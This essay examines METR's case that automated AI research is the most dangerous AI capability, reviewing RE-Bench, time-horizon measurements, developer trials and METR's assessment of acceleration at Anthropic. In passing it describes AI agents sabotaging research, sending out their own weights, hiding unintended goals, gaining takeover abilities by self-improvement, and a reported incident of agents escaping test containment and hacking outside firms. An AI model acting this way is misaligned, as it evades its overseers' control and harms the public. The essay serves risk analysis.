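# METR's case for automated AI research as the central dangerous capability

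## Why does METR single out the automation of AI research?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI systems for abilities that could lead to catastrophe. Since 2024 it has paid special attention to the ability to do AI research, because it is concerned that systems with this ability could drive AI progress faster than anyone can make it safe.

METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, another AI safety nonprofit. According to METR's *Updates* list, the team announced in September 2023 that it would split from its parent and took its present name that December. In 2023 it mainly tested whether a language model, given tools and a computer, could copy itself to other machines and keep itself running without help. In May 2024 METR began recruiting engineers for a new project to test models' ability to do AI research.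 "It's hard to bound the risk from systems that can substantially improve themselves," METR wrote in a recruitment notice, warning that dangerous abilities might emerge far more quickly than humanity could respond.

METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Donations pay for most of its work, and METR states that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. It also prototyped an approach that many developers have since adopted, in which a company ties its safeguards to its models' measured abilities. Such a policy uses capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has said that stronger safeguards or other action will be needed.

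Automated AI research, which companies usually call "AI R&D automation", means AI systems doing some or all of the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. The work includes thinking up experiments, writing faster code, building the datasets and practice tasks on which models train, and monitoring long training runs. Partial automation matters because a large speed-up could come well before full automation. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, missed this possibility in the argument of its February 2026 risk report.

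### The argument

METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), written in March 2025 after the White House science office invited comments on a national AI plan, gives two reasons for singling out the automation of AI research. One is that if AI systems do the research, they may improve "far more rapidly than AI developers can safely manage", and human developers may lose control of the pace and direction of progress. METR added that extremely rapid change could destabilise society even if people kept control of the systems.

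The other reason is that a hostile state or group might steal an "automated AI researcher", obtain it through a leak, or imitate it. Stealing an ordinary model gives the thief that model's abilities, but an automated researcher could also be used to build new systems specialised for harm. METR expected that better-intentioned rivals would then rush their own decisions to keep up. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), a paper on safeguards for automated AI research, adds that a model that copies itself out of a company could go on improving itself elsewhere.

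Pieced together from METR's documents and the statements of its staff, the argument has five premises:

1. AI systems can do, or soon will be able to do, much of the research and engineering behind better AI.
2. When they do it, AI capabilities advance faster.
3. Safeguards, and the institutions that oversee them, cannot speed up enough to keep pace.
4. The acceleration happens inside AI companies, before any public release.
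5. Other dangerous abilities, such as those useful for weapons or cyberattacks, therefore arrive sooner.

People can already test whether AI can do AI research and whether progress then speeds up. To do this, METR has built the RE-Bench benchmark and a measure called the time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities at the company were advancing roughly twice as fast as before.

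One could be true without the other, because research takes computing power as well as labour. A company with any number of AI researchers still has to run their experiments on the chips it has. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, METR's founder Beth Barnes agreed that computing power is a key bottleneck, and that it tightens as AI takes over the labour, since the AI researchers run on chips too. But cheap labour can get more research out of the same chips. Better kernels (the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic) might run an experiment in half the time. Higher-quality training data makes the same computing power go further, and an AI that watches every experiment can stop the unpromising ones early. Wiblin acknowledged that the loop might still peter out if each improvement is much harder to find than the last.

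The claim about safeguards is a forecast and has less support. In the White House response, METR called the science of rigorously arguing that an AI system is safe "extremely nascent", and noted that executives at major developers had indicated their security would not yet stop a hostile state. These were real shortfalls in 2025, but they do not show that the work could never catch up, especially if AI can help with it.

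The claim that dangerous abilities will arrive sooner is also a forecast, though it assumes less. If general capability rises faster, the abilities that matter for weapons and hacking probably will too, unless developers find a way to hold back those abilities in particular.

### Danger before release

A new law or a change in company habits could make the premise about company secrecy false. Developers have mostly tested models for dangerous abilities shortly before releasing them. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued that this timing suits a car or a child's toy, where the main risk falls on the buyer. A powerful AI model can endanger the public before it leaves the company. A thief can steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, at any time after training, and an employee can misuse the model. An AI agent pursuing goals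 that nobody intended could sabotage research during internal use or send its own weights outside the company.

METR also pointed out that training is harder to reverse than release. Withdrawing a product ends its misuse by customers, but someone can steal the weights as long as they exist. METR therefore asked companies to forecast abilities before training, test before widespread internal use, and protect whistleblowers. It still thought testing before release was likely to be necessary.

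The point applies especially to automated research, because the natural first user of an AI researcher is the company that made it. Barnes told Wiblin that companies have a very strong incentive to automate their own research and that nobody was monitoring what they did internally. A company that has spent heavily on training a model will also find it hard to leave the model unused. Barnes suggested, as "a bit of a hot take", that delaying a release could be worse than going ahead with it. Outsiders can examine a public model and raise the alarm, and the company can then withdraw it, but they can't examine a model that is only used inside the company.

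The events of 2026 bear much of this out. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes that a reader who saw only Anthropic's public models could believe that progress had continued at its old rate apart from one jump, but not once the unreleased models are included. METR saw the internal data because Anthropic offered access, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public therefore received a reduced version of the warning, through an arrangement that depended on Anthropic's consent.

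### How strong is the claim?

In its White House response, METR sorted capabilities into two groups and did not rank automated research as the top danger. The first group, which "would directly threaten public safety or national security", consists of developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and attacking computer systems. The second group, which "would amplify risks from AI systems", consists of automated AI research, long-horizon autonomy (carrying out long tasks without supervision) and the subversion of human controls.

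Automated AI research endangers people less directly than a capability such as pathogen design, which is dangerous as soon as someone with bad intentions can use it. When a model trains a better model, how much harm follows depends on what the better model can do and who controls it. METR called automated research "of particular concern", but discussed it alongside two other factors, long-horizon autonomy and the chance that AI systems will hide unintended goals. Its first recommendation was better security at AI companies, and its fourth was measuring how far research had been automated.

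METR currently describes its mission as studying whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, and it lists fully autonomous AI research at the far end of the range of abilities it has measured.

Some METR staff go further. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that the ability to automate AI research is "both approximately sufficient and approximately necessary for really dangerous things to happen". In Barnes's view, it is sufficient because a company that automates its research could quickly reach capabilities it is not equipped to handle, while its staff lose track of what data the AI systems are producing and what is going on generally. As for necessity, Barnes expects the first very dangerous models to lack some of the abilities they would need to take over. A model that is good at AI research and gets hold of some computing power could develop those abilities itself.

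Wiblin restated this as a model with eight of the ten abilities it needs. Barnes added that if a model can improve itself, tests of its other abilities stop being a guide to what it might do. For example, a finding that a model cannot plan a cyberattack is reassuring only as long as the model stays as it is. This is probably the best reason for an evaluator to single out AI research.

Joel Becker of METR argued on the Latent Space podcast, in the episode *METR's Joel Becker on exponential Time Horizon Evals*, that the ability to contribute to real research and development is the most dangerous class of capability, because a model could use it to improve itself and set off an intelligence explosion. This is a loop in which AI improves AI ever faster until it far exceeds human ability. Becker also thought the full loop was further off than many people assume, because research contains a long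 tail of steps that AI had not yet automated.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calls METR's finding about Anthropic the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years, and "much bigger than" the Hugging Face attack, a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents. Ajeya Cotra, another member of METR's staff, wrote the piece in a personal capacity.

"Most dangerous" is one staff member's view, and "approximately necessary" is Barnes's. Barnes's phrase fits the danger Barnes had in mind, an AI system that takes power for itself, but it doesn't fit terrorism, because a terrorist could get help from a chatbot that can't improve itself.

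### Direct threats may arrive first

Some of the direct threats are already here. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* treated that model as having reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers non-novel weapons. The month before, the OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* recorded that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from controlled environments during security tests and hacked outside companies. METR's website no longer includes finding new cybersecurity exploits and fixes among the things AI will probably do some day, and a footnote explains that "AI systems can now do this."

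Automated research had done less visible damage by then. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. Mowshowitz thinks the attention is lopsided, and in *Anthropic Risk Report* calls it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models.

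Part of the answer is METR's distinction between threats and amplifiers. An amplifier can matter even if other dangerous capabilities arrive before it. If a model can already help with known weapons, faster research means less time to prepare for a model that can help design new ones. The 2024 remark about bounding risk is another part of the answer. A company that knows its model can help with a given class of weapon can build filters against that use, but nobody can list in advance what a self-improving system will learn to do.

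But filters also fail. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its automatic filters (classifiers) that bore on its rating for chemical and biological risk. Someone deciding what to fix this month would have good reason to start with that kind of gap. METR's argument better supports watching automated research for signs that all the other dangers are about to speed up. The hacking incidents also fit METR's warning about unreleased systems, since the agents did their damage during tests.

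### Acceleration cuts both ways

If AI can do AI research, it can also do safety research, find security holes before attackers do, and help design better monitoring. If it accelerated this protective work as much as it accelerated capabilities, the world would be no worse prepared at each level of capability, contrary to the premise that safeguards cannot keep pace.

Barnes concedes much of this argument. In the interview, Barnes described having once thought of safety and capability as advancing at separate speeds, so that anything that sped up capability made matters worse. Barnes now thinks it just as reasonable to see progress in both as depending on how capable AI has become. Better models give safety researchers more realistic systems to study and can take over some of their work. Barnes imagined that almost all technical safety work might happen right before a disaster would otherwise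 occur, because only then could AI do so much of it. In that case, the share of effort going to safety at that point would matter most.

That makes the dispute about how companies allocate AI labour rather than about speed, and METR's worry has more force there. Companies specialise in making models more capable, and a company racing its competitors has an obvious reason to spend every extra hour of AI labour on that. AI labour may well also help safety research less than capability research, even where a company pays for equal amounts of both. Barnes said that models do best on problems that someone can isolate and check automatically. Much capability research has this form, since a faster program or a higher benchmark score is easy to verify, but it is much harder to score whether a model is concealing its goals. That inference about safety research is based on how models behaved in 2025,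 and better methods for checking safety work would weaken it.

Other safeguards depend on people and buildings. In the White House response, METR suggested developing highly secure hardware and data centres, setting formal standards and enabling the government to review developers' safety plans. It also warned that research into ways of assuring safety would take time to build up. AI can draft a standard in minutes, but agencies still have to agree on it and companies have to comply. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* therefore treats the arrival of strong autonomous research ability as a natural deadline for having the main safety, security and governance measures in place.

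## What do METR's tests show that AI can do?

METR has two main tests of the premise that AI can do much of the research and engineering behind better AI. RE-Bench, from 2024, compares AI agents with human experts on small research problems. The time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025, is the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Horizons have grown from seconds to about a working week, almost entirely on work that a computer can check. In November 2026 METR also reported tests of research judgment, where models do worse and progress is harder to measure.

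### RE-Bench

In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave human experts and AI agents the same seven problems in machine-learning engineering. Each problem comes with a working but unimpressive starting solution, a machine with one to six H100s (powerful Nvidia AI chips), and a way to score progress. The 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts.

In one problem, Optimize a Kernel, the contestant has to speed up a program that computes a prefix sum, which is a running total along a long list of numbers. A faster program scores higher, provided its answers are still correct.

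METR scales the scores so that the starting solution gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1:

scaled score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

On problems scored by speed, the result is the logarithm of the running time. If the starting program takes eight seconds and the reference program takes two, a program that takes four seconds scores 0.5, because it has halved the time once and the reference halved it twice. Experts scored above zero in 82% of their attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%, so the problems were hard but possible in a day.

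The comparison also allows "best-of-k" sampling, in which a contestant makes k separate attempts and only the highest score counts. A 32-hour budget might therefore cover four experts working eight hours each, or an agent making sixteen two-hour runs.

With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents used OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best models.

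Most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero. But the agents submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, and occasionally one was very good. On the kernel problem, both models found solutions that beat those of all nine experts who tried it. Taking the best of many tries therefore favors agents that produce solutions quickly, but it only helps if there is a way to tell which try was best.

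The crossover mattered because real research projects last for weeks or months. The experts gained more from each extra hour than the agents did, so a company that replaced its engineers with agents in 2024 would probably have gotten worse results on any project longer than a day. Wijk and colleagues reasoned that agents that do much worse than experts under equal conditions probably can't automate the experts' jobs.

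A good score would prove less, because the test problems are smaller than those in real research engineering and have clearer goals and quicker feedback. But giving agents and experts equal time may understate what the agents can do, because an agent's hour costs far less than an expert's and a company could afford many more tries.

METR later put the RE-Bench problems into a larger collection, which it uses to calculate a single time horizon for each model.

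### How METR calculates a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring an AI system's ability in human working time. The reason, according to METR's accompanying blog post of the same title (2025), is that AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for any single step. If so, longer tasks should be harder for them in a fairly regular way.

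The calculation has four steps, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes in detail:

1. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task. They have about five years' experience on average and get the same instructions as the AI agents. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task.
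2. METR gives the model tools and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers then check for runs that passed by cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of β. For a model with a four-hour horizon and, for simplicity, a β of 1, the curve predicts success on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. This model's 80% horizon is therefore one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

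A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, not to how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or many copies of a model could split them up. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

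The tasks come from RE-Bench, from a larger collection called HCAST, and from a set of shorter software problems. They mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

### The trend

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, reached about two hours, according to the summary *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). That is nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years. In the March 2025 paper, METR estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

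Growth in time horizons has since sped up. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). A forum post about the new estimates, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, put growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before. Tenfold annual growth means doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) took up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

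In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the longest time horizon of any AI model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about twelve hours. In March, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

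METR's capability update of November 20, 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers public models and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) took both figures from a report in The Information. The slowdown expected in the forum post had not arrived. Faisal also gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months, but that is closer to the later, faster trend than to the seven months METR reported in March 2025.

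The difference between the two rates is large over a few years. A working month is about 167 hours, so going from one-hour tasks to month-long tasks takes about 7.4 doublings. That would take 52 months at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, and 27 months at the new rate of one every 3.6 months. Going from 40-hour tasks to month-long tasks takes only about two doublings, which would take 14 months at the old rate and seven at the new one.

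### How far to trust the numbers

All of these dates are for a 50% success rate, which would be too low for an employee. METR also measures 80% horizons and finds a very similar trend, so they should grow at the same pace but reach each task length later. In the example with a β of 1, the 80% horizon reaches any given length two doublings after the 50% horizon does. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

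How useful a 50% success rate is depends on whether someone can easily spot the failures and whether trying again helps. METR's results for GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, show that trying again often doesn't help. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again could be expected to help only with the mixed group.

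Long tasks are also hard to measure. To time a forty-hour task with three people, METR has to pay for three working weeks, and some of the people may fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and that much longer ones were necessary. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or about 13 months of progress at the faster rate. The November update added longer tasks, but Faisal says their human times are mostly estimates.

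Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than they affect the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating each human time as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28–47%.

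If METR's human completion times are all too long by the same factor, every time horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. An error that varies with task length is more serious because it could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, that METR had used more skilled people for harder tasks.

Doublings of the time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold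 increases. The leading models are already well past 30 minutes, so this finding casts more doubt on how fast they were improving a few years ago than on the recent trend.

The pace of growth is more certain than the time horizon of any one model. The estimate of "about a working week" could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is only a few months of progress at the current rate.

### From tests to real work

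A program can pass its automatic tests and still be poor work. Human maintainers, who decide what goes into a shared codebase, rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* attributes the rejections to poor code quality and broken project conventions. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it used automatic scoring.

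Researchers at companies also work on code they know well, whereas METR's contractors start each task without knowing the code. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. METR thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long the same work would take an expert in their everyday job.

In November 2026, internal data from OpenAI and Google suggested that AI models could do much less than METR's chart implied. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the data with horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons covered most of a day's work, 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal reports the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

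The long horizons in Naam's comparison are projections from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rather than direct METR measurements. Some of the gap may also come from how people measure a task's length. If a company's staff estimate how long a job would take someone who already knows the code, they will give a shorter time than METR's contractors would need.

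Familiarity with the code doesn't explain why the gap is growing, though. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Staff may have given the agents messier work as the agents improved, or progress on tidy tasks may carry over only partly to real ones. Four months of data from one company isn't enough to tell whether either explanation is right.

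In November 2026, Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, also tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees, even though two had the highest scores on its index.

### Judgment

The weak results on real work fit how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for most code and mathematics. It is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress might not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

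In its November update, METR tested this kind of work directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is a realistic sample of AI research, since METR's own staff design evaluations. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Accounts of the evaluation-design results don't quite agree. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. The same summary quotes METR as rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. According to Faisal, no design was good enough for METR to use. Designs that only just reach the bar can still fall short of that, so METR's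 rating is probably a better guide than a flat statement that the models failed.

The models went from clearly below the bar to borderline in a year, which is real progress, but nobody can turn it into a doubling time. METR has few judgment tasks, and it scores this one by its own staff's opinion of what would be useful. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models fell short.

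AI's poor judgment is a bigger obstacle to full automation than to partial automation. A company can have people choose the research directions and give AI the programming, the experiments and anything else that a computer can check. Long horizons on checkable tasks are good evidence that AI can do a large part of that work, particularly where people can divide a project into well-defined pieces.

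Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. That is a problem for METR, which wants to warn people before AI can run research by itself. METR has so few tests of judgment that it might not discover models had become good at choosing research directions until after a company had begun to rely on them to do so.

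## Is AI already speeding up AI research, and would the effect compound?

AI is probably already speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's best estimate is that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, mainly because of AI. It is much less clear whether the effect will compound. The evidence covers one company for about a year, and Anthropic has kept most of it private.

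Good test results don't settle either question. A model that can finish a week-long programming task saves little time if engineers then have to check and repair its work, or if researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

### Timing developers with and without AI

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers described each task in advance, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for it. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

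METR (2026) described a follow-up with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time AI appeared to help. The returning developers took 18% less time with it and the new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown.

METR considers the new figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from joining. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and the true time saving is probably larger. METR thinks AI tools were speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it can't say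 how much more.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher can do. Staff surveys are weaker evidence. When Anthropic cited one in its February 2026 risk report, METR objected to the sample size and the framing, and pointed to its own research showing that people estimate such effects badly.

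### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR could avoid some of these problems by measuring how fast the models themselves were improving. It worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its assessment on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use.

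Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access had limits. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's own scores for them. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed as a possible conflict of interest that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague reviewed that person's work.

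The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared two growth rates:

acceleration factor = AECI growth per year since October 2025 / AECI growth per year from March 2024 to October 2025

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in nearly two.

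The real uncertainty is wider than the interval, which, as Brinsa explains, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

Including models from all developers lowered the factor to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could make its later growth look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

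If Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025, a return to normal would also look like acceleration. Progress has sped up before without much help from AI systems doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them with more reinforcement learning. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the earlier speedup can't explain the new one, but another advance in training methods might explain part of it.

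Considering all the evidence, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the baseline period, though METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The judgment is about well-specified tasks, where models are strongest, and METR was unsure how far it applies to other work.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On a simple reading, if the pace of progress had doubled, it would have risen by 20% without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

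The interviews are consistent with a mix of causes, including AI and hiring. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that they tried far more ideas with AI. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

METR was mostly describing AI that helps human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

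Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and used it on most of the key evidence. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of the bottlenecks and forecasts that METR examined. METR could at least tell readers where a redaction mattered to its conclusions.

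Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, because a full account of what speeds up AI research would be valuable to every competitor, and publishing it could worsen the race METR worries about.

The published benchmark analysis supports some acceleration, but by itself it is consistent with anything from a slight increase to nearly a tripling. Because of the redactions, the public has to rely heavily on METR's judgment for the claim that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration and for the claim about bottlenecks. Full disclosure might not settle the argument, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena that evidence, which would at least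 let someone besides METR and Anthropic interpret it.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, because progress also depends on things other than their labour. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, estimated how much more in a three-step calculation.

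**To double the pace of AI progress, software has to improve more than twice as fast.** Cotra measures a model's capability by its "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add. Suppose training compute and algorithms each contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If training compute still contributes one, doubling the total to four requires algorithms to contribute three, which means improving three times as fast. If algorithms had contributed twice as much as training compute to begin with, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

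**Labour has to rise by the square of that.** Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute (the computing power for testing ideas) matter equally, in a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

With the same experiment compute, doubling algorithmic progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

**Ideas get harder to find.** Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so each new one takes more work. Keeping up the doubled pace for several months therefore requires more labour than reaching it did. Cotra raises the estimated increase in labour to "maybe" tenfold.

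Tenfold labour here means each researcher does ten days of work in a day, including reading, thinking and talking to colleagues. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because large teams are harder to coordinate.

The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. If progress were only 1.3 times as fast, which METR considers plausible, the first two steps would give two to three times as much labour, close to Kwa's estimate from the code data. The answer also depends on the formula, because the necessary increase in labour is even larger if experiment compute counts for more than labour.

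A very large answer can also be a reason to doubt the premise. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff even four times as fast in this sense. Someone who still thinks so could conclude that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR believes. Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff now report a roughly twelvefold gain, surprisingly close to ten. But the figure comes from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

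### Would the effect compound?

If faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, progress could keep accelerating. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

Davidson (2026) explains in *Updates from METR report* that this conclusion needs two separate claims: that AI will soon fully automate AI research, and that full automation would cause an intelligence explosion. Davidson, who writes for the research group Forethought, takes METR's findings as strong evidence for the first claim and moderate evidence for the second. Even if AI took over the research next year, progress could settle at a much faster pace without accelerating further.

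Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages:

1. Better AI supplies more research labour.
2. More labour increases the total research effort, which also depends on computing power.
3. More research effort produces better AI.

Progress accelerates, even with a fixed supply of chips, if each improvement brings the next one sooner, and it slows if each takes longer than the one before. Davidson thinks METR's findings make the link from better AI to more labour look much stronger than expected. Two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have brought a very large increase in labour.

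**Computing power** could weaken the second stage. The pace of progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless computing power grows too. Davidson finds it more plausible that a shortage of chips limits the speed-up to several times today's pace, but a twofold speed-up is too small to test this. Cotra's formula has no such limit, because in it enough labour can always make up for scarce chips. Developers may also find some better algorithms only by training at a larger scale, however much labour they have. METR didn't identify any bottlenecks that would slow progress over the next year, which slightly supports the case for acceleration, but METR isn't confident about this and Anthropic redacted the details.

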